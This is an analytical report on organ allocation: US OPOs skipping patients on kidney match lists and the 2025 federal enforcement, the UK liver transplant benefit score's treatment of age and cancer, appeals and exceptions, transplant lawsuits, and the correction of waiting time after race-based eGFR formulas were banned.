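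But the KDPI leaves out much of what a surgeon sees. Guan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model that better predicts whether a donor's kidneys will go unused. They trained it on donors from January 2022 to June 2023 and tested it on 6,090 donors from the following six months. The model used the donor's medical history and the refusals that programs had entered by the time surgeons cut off the blood supply. One of the most useful signals was the number of programs that had refused on behalf of more than five patients at once, which suggests a problem with the kidney rather than with a particular patient. A model given these refusals did slightly better than one given biopsy results instead.

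| Donors in the test | Number | Average predicted risk that the kidneys would go unused |
|---|---|---|
| All kidneys placed in order | 3,734 | 22% |
| At least one kidney placed out of sequence | 960 | 40% |
| No kidney used | 1,396 | 72% |

OPOs were therefore choosing kidneys that were harder to place than average, though most were more promising than the ones that went unused. The model overestimates waste overall. It predicted an average risk of about 36% across all the donors in the test, but only 23% had kidneys that nobody used. Its predictions are therefore better for ranking donors than for counting rescued organs, and they don't show that skipping saved 40% of these kidneys.

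The comparison may also be unfair to OPOs. If staff skipped down the list and still failed to place a kidney, the records do not show the attempt, and the donor appears in the bottom row of the table. The model's training data also come from a period when OPOs were already skipping patients, so the model would give a low predicted risk of waste to a type of kidney that OPOs regularly rescued this way.

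### Did skipping reduce waste?

National trends offer little evidence that skipping patients reduces waste. Hooper Lundy reports that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while out-of-sequence transplants increased almost ninefold. The OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* also says that waste has risen along with skipping. In Guan and colleagues' sample from 2022 and 2023, 27.5% of kidneys recovered for transplant went unused.

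The trend does not prove that skipping failed, because OPOs were also recovering organs from more complicated donors and sending kidneys farther, and both changes would tend to increase waste as well as skipping. Without the open offers, even more kidneys might have gone unused. But the trend does rule out the strongest defense of skipping, that a large increase in it visibly reduces waste.

There is little direct evidence. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the KDPI to select kidneys for faster offers and did not increase the number transplanted. In Biscotti and colleagues' paper, one OPO reports that after revising its pathway for hard-to-place kidneys, it wasted 7% fewer and placed kidneys 290 positions earlier on the match run. This before-and-after comparison comes from the organization that designed the pathway. The OPO also says the pathway does not bypass allocation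 policy, so its success would support organized rescue routes more than improvised ones.

To find out whether skipping patients works, researchers would need to know how often OPOs do it and still fail to place the organ. A better test would use a fixed definition of "hard to place" and randomly assign kidneys that meet it to the ordinary list or a rescue route.

### The 2025 directive and the missing rescue route

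The OPTN was already developing an official process for placing organs at risk of going to waste when HRSA intervened. A task force it set up in 2023 had drafted a protocol for kidneys with a KDPI of 75 or higher, which the OPTN's *Accelerated placement of hard-to-place kidneys* lists as pending. HRSA told the OPTN to delay such protocols. Its directive of February 21, 2025 allowed the work to resume, provided that the OPTN published every protocol and its results.

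Most of the directive was about enforcement. HRSA ordered the OPTN to define what counts as an offer, prohibit offers to programs instead of patients, and decide how OPOs may communicate offers. It also required audits of OPOs that rely heavily on the refusal code "Other, specify," and a public tool showing how often patients lose access to organs because of skipping. The OPTN had revised its refusal codes only twice in 25 years.

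In its March 31 reply, the OPTN estimated that new rules on offers would take 19 to 36 months from the day HRSA approved the plan. The same package was to include criteria for when an OPO may depart from the list. HRSA had already declared that the wastage clause did not protect OPOs, so they faced years in which they could not rely on that clause to depart from the list and had no national criteria to replace it.

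An August 11, 2025 notice to members, reposted in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025), says that allocation out of sequence covers offers and acceptances as well as transplants, so an attempt can count even if no transplant follows. On August 27, HHS (2025) launched a public dashboard that shows possible cases by organization and period. The OPTN identifies these cases from bypass codes, so an OPO that records its skips as ordinary refusals could appear to skip patients less often than it does.

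The kidney committee's plan for a national rescue route ran into a similar problem with data. It would have treated any kidney as hard to place if it had been in cold storage for more than six hours at acceptance. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), HRSA relayed in a letter the objection that the system cannot establish how long a kidney had been in storage when an OPO first offered it out of sequence. Nobody could then check whether the OPO had waited long enough. The objection is serious because, without that check, an OPO could qualify an ordinary kidney simply by recording a late time.

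In September 2025, the OPTN's executive committee recommended keeping its authority to run pilots until the end of 2026 (OPTN, 2025). Each pilot would need the board's approval, a time limit and a public description.

A more promising design reached the board in January 2026. OPTN (2026) describes an expedited pathway in which several programs would evaluate a kidney at the same time if it met set criteria. The kidney would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose program accepts it. In the earlier example, ten programs could answer within 30 minutes rather than five hours, and the patient at position 35 would get the kidney instead of the patient at position 460. This would remove much of the delay that OPOs give as their reason for skipping patients. However, surgical teams would have more work, because they would evaluate many kidneys that go to patients at other programs.

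By April 2026, early data showed less skipping than in 2025, according to the board summary in OPTN (2026), which gives no figures. The board attributed the decline to closer oversight. Parts of the reform, however, were still in development or on hold. In August, 18 months after the directive, the board was preparing to vote on sending its definition of an offer out for public comment, according to the agenda in OPTN (2026).

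If OPOs are skipping fewer patients and have no other rescue route, more kidneys could be going to waste. Transplant counts alone are not enough to tell whether this is happening. US surgeons performed fewer kidney transplants in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of deceased donors also fell, so enforcement is not the obvious cause. *CMS Makes Push to Maximize Donor Organs* (2026) reports that public trust in donation had dipped after accounts of patients who showed signs of consciousness when staff presumed them dead. A fairer test would compare the share of recovered kidneys that went unused before and after the directive, among donors of similar quality, at OPOs that had often skipped patients and at OPOs that rarely had.

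## Britain's liver score and its narrow room for discretion

Before March 2018, a British hospital that was offered a liver usually chose which of its patients would get it. Livers went to transplant centers by geographic zone, and each center ranked its patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe. The National Liver Offering Scheme ended that choice for most livers from donors declared brain-dead. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that allocates organs, now offers these livers to named patients anywhere in the country. The patient's hospital can accept or refuse, but it cannot give the liver to someone else on its list.

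Britain's liver transplant list is small by American standards, with 781 patients in March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. A formula called the transplant benefit score (TBS) ranks most of these patients.

### How the score works

The score estimates how many days a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer, then subtracts how many days the patient would live without a transplant. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after surgery. The original version used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 and 6. The patient's data include age, type of disease, fluid in the abdomen and blood tests such as bilirubin, creatinine and INR. For liver cancer, they also include the size and number of tumors. The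 donor's data include age, cause of death and diabetes, so a patient's score differs for each liver.

Hospitals must keep sending NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) up-to-date patient data for the calculation, according to its *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025). A new blood test can therefore change a patient's rank, as it can in the United States. In May 2023 NHSBT set the effect of hospital admission to zero in the models for patients without cancer, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. This removed a possible incentive to admit patients to raise their scores.

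The five-year limit has a large effect on younger patients. Suppose two people are competing for a liver, and each would live exactly as long as predicted:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 2 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 33 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 3 years | 4 years |
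| Gain within ten years | 8 years | 9 years |

The younger patient would gain three times as much life but ranks second, because the formula counts only the first five years. If both patients would die within a year without a transplant, they would tie at 4. The five-year limit therefore removes younger patients' advantage after the transplant, but they fall behind only if the formula also predicts that they would survive longer without one.

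Extending the limit to ten years would not change the order in this example, because the younger patient ranks higher only when the limit exceeds 13 years. With real patients, the order would probably change at a shorter limit, since some older recipients die within the first few years.

The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people.

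### The dispute over age

In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues modeled the score for patients at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. They combined real ages and blood tests with synthetic data for the other variables. Of the 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were sick enough to join the list. Seven patient groups later quoted the study in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The table shows medians. UKELD is a British score that, like MELD, measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests.

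| | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally sick by both UKELD and MELD, yet the older patients scored almost twice as high. Nearly all of the difference in score comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days, compared with only 26 days for predicted survival with a transplant.

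This supports an argument that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and two coauthors make in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They point out that most groups of patients can expect to live about four and a half of the five years after a transplant. The estimate of survival after a transplant therefore hardly separates one patient from another, so a scheme meant to rank people by benefit ranks them mostly by need.

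If the score mainly measures need, the dispute depends on whether older patients really die so much sooner without a transplant. Equal UKELD scores don't settle this, because UKELD leaves out age, and a 65-year-old may well be in more danger than a 35-year-old with the same blood tests. But a threefold difference in predicted survival is large, and the Edinburgh researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. Patients leave the waiting-list data when they receive a liver, so nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it.

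The score can severely disadvantage younger patients. In the Edinburgh model, some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh results suggest that reaching such a score was very difficult for many of them, but not impossible for all. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

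NHSBT defends the system on the grounds that it saves lives. The Edinburgh researchers agree that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018, and that death rates became about equal across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. If older patients needed a larger share of livers to bring their death rate level with everyone else's, they were probably in more danger to begin with. This is some evidence that the formula was right to treat older patients as being at higher risk, but it does not show that the formula gave age the right weight.

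The improvement is also less clear in the longer record. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults joining the list for a non-emergency transplant died or became too sick within a year. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The share who died or became too sick within two years was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. The share who received a transplant within a year has varied from 59% to 74%, so the supply of livers and the pandemic have probably affected deaths as much as the ranking has. National sharing began on the same day as the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some of the early gain may have come from sending livers to regions with sicker patients.

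NHS Blood and Transplant wanted the scheme to reduce deaths on the waiting list and gain more years of life from each liver, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly, which is reassuring because sicker recipients might have done worse. But one-year survival is weak evidence of the total years gained, which depend on what happens decades later.

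Even if the formula were perfectly accurate, people would still disagree about its ethics. Aiming for equal death rates assumes that every death is equally bad. The patient group that objected in 2015 argued that someone who dies at 30 loses more years of life than someone who dies at 65, and that a long wait does more harm to someone starting a career or a family. Trivedi added that younger patients are more often born with liver disease or develop it as children. Narayanan and colleagues object less to the principle than to how it was chosen, and want a wider public debate about maximizing years of life.

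They suggest three ways to reduce the age gap: collect better data, adjust the ranking to produce an agreed age distribution among recipients, or drop age from the formula. They like the last option least, though it is the easiest to explain. If older patients are in more danger than their blood tests indicate, dropping age would cause more of them to die waiting.

### A prediction that made no sense for liver cancer

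*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, described a separate problem with how the score treated liver cancer. If two patients were identical except that one had cancer, the formula predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, and so gave that patient a lower score. Patients with liver cancer often have healthier livers than others on the list, but the formula had already taken their blood tests into account.

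The error probably arose because the developers used separate models for patients with and without cancer, based on different groups of people. Each model could look reasonable on its own, so the error showed up only when someone entered the same patient into both.

Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding the period in 2020 when NHSBT suspended it. NHSBT recalculated the models in October 2022. Two and a half years later, the seven patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked. The ninety-month review shows that liver cancer patients fell from 20% of adult non-emergency registrations in the year before the scheme to 17% in 2024–2025, but these figures do not measure how many of them received a liver.

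### Where hospitals still choose

The score decides fewer cases than its prominence suggests. UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first 90 months, and NHS Blood and Transplant gives figures for four of the main routes:

| Who or what determined the recipient | Livers transplanted, March 2018–September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Transplant benefit score | 2,389 |
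| Waiting time, for patients with variant syndromes | 209 |
| Hospital, after a fast-track offer | 777 |
| Hospital, for donors whose hearts had stopped | 1,699 |

The score therefore determined the recipient about as often as hospitals chose one. The comparison is approximate because the first two rows leave out the spring and early summer of 2020. Most of the remaining transplants went to emergency patients, children and others with special priority, or took place during those months.

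Patients on the super-urgent list come before everyone else. They have sudden liver failure, or a new liver that is failing soon after transplant, and may die within days. NHSBT ranks them by blood group and time on the list, but their surgeons can negotiate some exceptions. A hospital with two super-urgent patients can take a liver for the lower-ranked one if it first discusses this with the surgeons whose patients are ranked between them. NHSBT does not monitor these arrangements. If a patient becomes super-urgent after another hospital has accepted a liver for a less urgent patient, the super-urgent patient's hospital can ask the other to give it up. If the less urgent patient has already heard about the offer, both surgeons must agree.

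Patients with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden worsening of long-standing liver disease, also rank above those with benefit scores. Hospitals have registered 96 patients with the condition since 2018.

**Variant syndromes.** Some people need a transplant because of complications that blood tests largely miss, such as constant itching or repeated bile duct infections. Both are common in primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars and narrows the bile ducts. *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* (Frolkis, Nayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that blood-test scores understate the burden of PSC, and that bile duct infections are not associated with a higher risk of death among PSC patients on the waiting list. A formula that counts only days of survival would therefore give these patients little priority,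 even if its predictions were perfect.

NHSBT keeps many of these patients out of the score. When a liver reaches the non-emergency stage, the computer randomly assigns it to either the variant list, with a 10% probability, or the main list. Variant patients whose weight is within 10 kg of the donor's are ranked by waiting time. The 10% is based on variant patients' share of new registrations. Over the 90 months, named offers led to about 40 transplants per 100 variant registrations and 36 per 100 registrations for chronic liver disease or liver cancer, so the split looks roughly proportional. NHSBT treats waiting time as a fair way to compare variant patients with one another, but does not try to compare severe itching with a risk of death.

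**Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped** still go to the nearest center, which can choose any suitable patient. They accounted for 19% of transplants in the year before the scheme and 26% over the following 90 months, so this form of discretion has grown. The charity PSC Support's *NLOS* calls it a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. But NHS Blood and Transplant says these livers are about twice as likely to fail. A younger patient who would wait too long under the score may get a transplant sooner by accepting a riskier liver.

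**Fast-track offers.** If centers refuse a liver for seven named patients because of a problem with the donor or the organ, NHSBT offers it to all centers at once and gives them 45 minutes to respond. Among centers that accept for non-emergency patients, the one with the highest-ranked patient usually gets the liver and can then use it for anyone suitable on its list. This works much like an American open offer, but a written rule sets when offers to named patients end and which center has priority. Of the 2,006 livers that went to fast track, surgeons transplanted 777.

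British surgeons, like American ones, can turn down a liver offered to a named patient, and they often do. Hospitals received 9,915 named offers in the 90 months. About 2,600 led to a transplant for the named patient, and about 4,200 more involved livers that eventually went to someone else. Patients who received named offers typically had two, but 69 had at least 11, and one had 34. Some of those patients may have been too ill on the day or hard to match for size. A surgeon who thinks the score has selected the wrong patient can also refuse the liver, but cannot direct it to the patient who seems to need it more.

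NHSBT relaxed this restriction once, early in the pandemic. From March 27 to July 9, 2020, hospitals could use a named offer for any clinically urgent patient on their list. Surgeons performed 140 adult non-emergency transplants in that period. The circumstances were too unusual for a fair comparison between the hospitals' choices and allocation by score.

### Can a doctor contest a score?

A doctor can correct or update the data behind a score but appears to have no way to appeal the result. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the *Financial Times* found in 2023 that doctors could not override the score and had no appeals process. NHSBT's allocation policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases but describes no procedure for raising an individual patient's benefit score. An American program in the same position could request an exception.

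Staff can add waiting time to a patient's registration. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026) says that staff should enter 150 days for a patient who already has 100 extra days and is due another 50. This can help patients whom NHSBT ranks by waiting time, such as those with variant syndromes, but probably not patients on the main list, because waiting time does not raise their score.

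Patients have also had trouble finding out their scores. The newspaper's investigation centered on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who has studied the score. By changing one number at a time, she saw how strongly age affected her result without needing to understand the statistics.

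### The National Appeals Panel

Britain's National Appeals Panel decides whether a patient may join the liver waiting list, but it does not rank patients on it. Ordinarily, a patient must be more likely to be alive in five years with a transplant than without one, according to the British Liver Trust, and must meet the national criteria for their disease. If a patient does not meet those criteria, the panel looks for a better than 50% chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life. The patient must also have a more than 9% risk of dying within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that a transplant should improve.

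The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received from 2011 to 2020 (85.9%), including all 10 for children. For adults, it approved 52 of 56 super-urgent appeals (93%) and 66 of 83 non-emergency ones (80%). Most of the patients it turned down had cancer.

Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 95 received a transplant, and 98% of them were alive after one year and 90% after five. Of the 23 who did not receive one, 10 came off the list because their condition worsened, and 2 died waiting. Approval gets a patient onto the list, after which the usual ranking applies. The panel can affect priority, however, by approving super-urgent status, which puts a patient ahead of everyone with a benefit score.

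### The 2025 review

NHSBT began consulting patients about the whole scheme in early 2025. The survey, which British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) publicized in March, reopened the choice between ranking patients by need, by expected survival after transplant and by benefit. The seven patient groups replied in April, asking NHSBT to have the formula independently reviewed, explain it more clearly to the public, reconsider the role of age and take quality of life into account. One patient described waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. Another had considered suicide while on the list.

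NHSBT presented draft recommendations at two webinars on September 23, 2025, as PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced. The charity's response six days later describes a substantial redesign:

- Patients would rank by a need-based score that goes beyond UKELD and could include quality of life.
- The score would not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Variant syndromes and cancers would join the same system as other conditions, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
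- Patients and clinicians would be able to calculate priority scores themselves.
- An appeals process for priority would begin immediately.

The proposals would bring Britain closer to the American system of a severity score plus exceptions. They would also replace the fixed 10% share for variant patients with a harder judgment about how many points severe itching or repeated infection should get relative to a risk of death. Giving those patients more points would shorten some very difficult waits, but other patients with a higher risk of dying would wait longer. PSC Support accepts that few validated tools exist for measuring quality of life in this setting. It also argues that an appeal is of little use unless patients can see and understand their scores.

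By November, NHSBT's statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December its medical director for transplantation announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, who cowrote the *Lancet* letter about implausible results, and Lisa Mumford, who heads NHSBT's transplant statistics, are leading that work, according to *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). The bulletin gives no start date for a new score or for appeals.

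Patients have some reason to worry about delay. PSC Support says NHSBT had gone more than five years without making agreed changes to the scheme. The charity wants hospitals to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until a new system has proved fair, because doctors can still use those livers to help a patient whom the score ranks too low.

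## Correcting an error for everyone

An exception helps only the patient whose transplant program asks for one. If a score underrates everyone with a particular condition, other patients with that condition stay too low on the list because their programs never applied or a stricter panel turned them down. The OPTN can instead change the rule, which moves every affected patient up at once. It has also restored waiting time to kidney patients who lost it under an old rule.

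### What a patient can do alone

US patients cannot file exception requests themselves, but they can ask their transplant program to file one, collect records that would support it, or register at another hospital. They can also comment on a proposed policy, write to the HHS Secretary or go to court. Comments and letters are unlikely to change a rule in the few weeks that a very sick patient may have left.

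In 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in Philadelphia with cystic fibrosis, went to court. The lung allocation score then ranked only patients aged 12 and over, and adult donors' lungs went to that group first, so Sarah came after all of them however sick she was. Perhaps 10 to 20 young children a year became lung donors, compared with about 1,700 adults. *Future prospects of pediatric lung transplantation* cites a study in which 22% of children died waiting for lungs, compared with 14.4% of adults.

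The family's lawyer said Sarah would probably die within weeks without a transplant, and members of Congress pressed the government to intervene, according to GBH's *Girl's Need Breathes Life Into Debate Over Organ Allocation* (2013). On June 5, hours after her parents sued, a federal judge granted a temporary order, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Girl's family goes to court over lung transplant* (2013). The order (Baylson, 2013) required the HHS Secretary to have the OPTN stop applying the "Under 12 Rule" to Sarah and compare her with older patients by medical severity. To carry out the order, the OPTN gave her a second database entry with a false birth date, according to Good Morning America. By June 7 a second child's family had sued and won a similar order.

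On June 10, the OPTN's executive committee kept the rule but created an exception that let a program ask the Lung Review Board to classify a child under 12 as an adolescent while the child kept their place among pediatric patients. Courthouse News reported that Sarah's parents applied the next day. But the court's extension of its order in *Murnaghan et al v. United States Department of Health & Human Services* (U.S. District Court, 2013) refers to the transplant center's application, and the OPTN's instructions in Webber, *Recommendation for Submitting Information and Evidence*, mention only requests from programs. The family's court victory therefore led to an exception that only a hospital could request.

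Sarah received adult lungs on June 12. Early reports did not establish whether she got them through her new place on the list or because the donor's family had chosen her. The lungs failed, and she had a second transplant three days later. She went home that August.

### Rule-making by lawsuit

A second lawsuit changed the rule for every lung patient. Until November 2017, lungs went first to patients in the territory of the OPO that recovered them, so a patient there could get lungs ahead of a sicker patient a few miles outside it. Miriam Holman, a 21-year-old in New York with pulmonary hypertension, challenged this in federal court. HHS told the OPTN to review the policy, and within days its executive committee replaced the territory with the area within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. The OPTN later ended local priority for livers and kidneys too.

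One objection to making rules this way is that a judge hears from one patient. The teenagers and adults whom Sarah would overtake had no lawyer at the hearing, and nobody could have named them. Access to a court also depends on money, publicity and location. According to *Expanded Statement from The Murnaghan Family Regarding Judge Michael M. Baylson's Ruling* (Murnaghan, 2013), the judge indicated that he would probably grant the same order to another child in his district who asked. An equally sick child elsewhere, or one whose parents couldn't find a lawyer, would have stayed behind the adults. Speed is also a problem, because a judge ruling within hours cannot study how well children do with adult lungs, and the OPTN redrew the lung boundaries in 2017 before asking for public comment.

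The reply is that the internal channels had failed. In the U.S. District Court's *Supplemental Memorandum* (2013), the judge cited testimony that the under-12 rule was almost nine years old. He also took the OPTN's decision to hold an emergency meeting as a sign of "legitimate questions" about the rule, according to Courthouse News (2013). Before the order, Sarah's doctors could not have asked the review board to rank her with older patients, because no such exception existed. Local priority for lungs lasted 17 years after the Final Rule limited the use of geography.

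This reply works better for the 2017 case than for the Murnaghan case. Holman's suit relied on a regulation that already applied to everyone, and the result covered every lung candidate. The Murnaghan order applied to one child, and its wider benefit came from an exception that the OPTN created afterward and could have created without a court order. Since 2023, the composite lung score has given children extra points instead of placing them behind older patients for adult lungs.

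### A formula that delayed Black patients

Adults on the kidney list start accumulating waiting time when they begin dialysis or, if they have already registered, when their kidney function falls to 20 milliliters per minute or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function (eGFR) from creatinine in the blood, and a normal value for an adult under 60 is above 90. From 1999, the most widely used equations raised the result for Black patients, by 21% in one version and 16% in another. The justification was a belief that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces that belief to a false theory and to studies with few Black participants.

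The 16% adjustment raised a result of 19 to 22, so the patient earned no waiting time. With the 21% adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to 16.5 before the reported figure reached 20. For a patient losing 2 points of kidney function a year, this delayed the start of waiting time by about 21 months. The adjustment could also delay referral to a specialist because it made the kidneys look healthier.

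The OPTN banned race-based equations for its purposes on July 27, 2022. The ban prevented new delays but left thousands of people on the list with start dates that were too late. From January 5, 2023, the OPTN therefore required every kidney program to notify all its candidates, search for Black patients' old test results, and request backdated waiting time for those who qualified. To qualify, a patient needed evidence of a result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. Such evidence was often available because laboratories used to print both figures on the same report.

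The committees behind the policy first proposed a voluntary search because they expected large programs to object to the work. Public comments strongly favored a requirement, so that a patient's chance of regaining waiting time would not depend on whether their hospital took part (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate*).

Committee members disagreed more about who should qualify. Some wanted to exclude patients who had already started dialysis, because late referral, which affects patients of every race, might have delayed them regardless of the formula. Others replied that the inflated result could have caused the late referral. The committees included dialysis patients and set no limit on how far back the credit could go.

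This makes the remedy more generous than the ordinary rule. Suppose two patients, one Black and one white, both have an unadjusted result of 19 in December 2020, and neither registers until 2022. If neither is on dialysis, the white patient's waiting time starts at registration, while the Black patient's can start in December 2020. That is fair if the formula caused the Black patient's late registration, but too generous if something else did. Old test results rarely show which was the cause for an individual, so the policy will sometimes give too much credit. It gives no credit to patients who died before the search began or who never reached the list.

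### How much time patients got back

In the first year, 13,528 patients had their waiting time corrected, and 2,867 of them received a transplant, according to the *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Of these patients, 7,484 had received a kidney, though some would have received one by then without the correction.

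The later figures come from a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, summarized in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The study followed 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025 and looked for a shift in transplant rates when the policy began. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for all other candidates did not change significantly.

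Restoring waiting time to one patient on a ranked list moves others down. With a fixed supply of kidneys, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of roughly 2.4 per 1,000 for the larger group of other candidates. The study's confidence interval for that group ran from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7, so a loss that large is unlikely. The overall transplant rate was rising, and the extra kidneys probably offset much of the effect. In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm patients of other races. Some patients still waited longer than they would have without the policy, though the group average doesn't show which ones.

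Using OPTN monitoring data, Li (2024) found in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* that Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% in the two years before the July 2022 ban to 30.2% in the two years after. A comparison group matters because part of that rise reflects Black patients' growing share of new registrations, which went from 29.3% to 30.1%. The table compares the four largest groups. The transplant figures cover patients who registered in the year before or after the ban, and the death rates cover two years on each side.

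| Group | Deceased donor transplant within a year, before | After | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Asian patients' chance of a transplant within a year rose as much as Black patients' did, although the policy did not restore any waiting time to them. Deaths fell in every group. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for patients' characteristics and, like Khazanchi, found a rise in transplants for Black candidates that other candidates did not share. It found no separate effect on deaths. So there is fairly good evidence that the policy brought Black patients more transplants, but no evidence yet that it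 reduced deaths on the waiting list.

Reports in 2026 described a plateau after the initial jump. The transplant rate among Black candidates fell by 0.1 transplants per 1,000 listings each month, but the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their relative gains. One would also expect a plateau from a one-time correction, since the policy will have less to correct as credited patients receive kidneys and fewer new candidates have old race-adjusted results. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says that the policy made up for a historical wrong and that getting onto the list remains the main obstacle.

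### The hospitals that had to find the records

Fewer than one in three Black candidates had waiting time restored. Many of the rest may not have qualified, including people who learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. But others probably didn't get time back because nobody could find the test result they needed.

At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the OPTN's contractor identified 274 possible candidates. By the time staff reviewed them, 26 had received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died, according to Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Of the remaining 213, 109 gained waiting time and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who gained time were more likely to have usable results from when they joined the list, while the others were more likely to have only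 blood tests from dialysis, which came too late to show the crucial result. Their earlier tests might have been done at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory.

Northwestern's overall success rate was 40%. Obayemi and colleagues cite rates of 26% and 54% at two other hospitals. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy nationally, says in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) that some centers may have been better at finding results or may have had more patients who qualified. Patients with better access to care probably had more old tests to find, so a remedy that depends on records can favor the better-off patients within the group it is meant to help.

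The OPTN has little information to judge how carefully each program searched. A working group had wanted each program to submit a list of every Black candidate and whether they qualified. That would have required another round of public comment, so the committees settled for a signed statement that the program had done the work. After six months, only 12 of 232 programs had submitted the statement, according to OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report*. All 230 active programs had submitted it by the deadline.

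*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes the stricter requirements that the OPTN's minority affairs committee asked the board for in June 2025. Programs would have to write down how they confirm a patient's race and which sources they search, tell every kidney candidate whether they found supporting records, and report the outcome of any request within 10 business days. A policy notice from that month lists these changes (OPTN, 2025). Hospitals objected most to the workload of notifying everyone who had registered since January 2024. The committee kept that requirement but gave them a year to comply.

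A patient who learns from this notification that the hospital found no records can look for them elsewhere. Khazanchi advises Black patients who joined the list recently to ask whether they qualify, since the duty to check did not end with the first year.

### Exceptions as evidence about the score

Repeated exception requests for the same condition suggest that a formula is missing something doctors can see. For example, the old lung allocation score underrated patients with pulmonary hypertension so often that the review board had a standard award for them, a score at the 90th percentile. In February 2015 the OPTN revised the score to include signs of strain on the right side of the heart, such as higher bilirubin and higher pressure in the large veins.

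*Impact of the 2015 LAS Revisions on Lung Candidates* (Lindblad, Goff and Chan, 2020) compared the year before the revision with the three years after it. Exception requests for patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels fell from 70 to 25 in the first year, then rose to 29 and 45. Before the revision, the median score used for matching, which includes exceptions, was 4.6 points above the median calculated score. By the third year the gap was 0.5 points, because the calculated score now included most of the priority that exceptions had added. These patients' transplant rate was 43% higher in the first year and 88% higher in the third, although the end of local priority in November 2017 may have contributed to the later figure.

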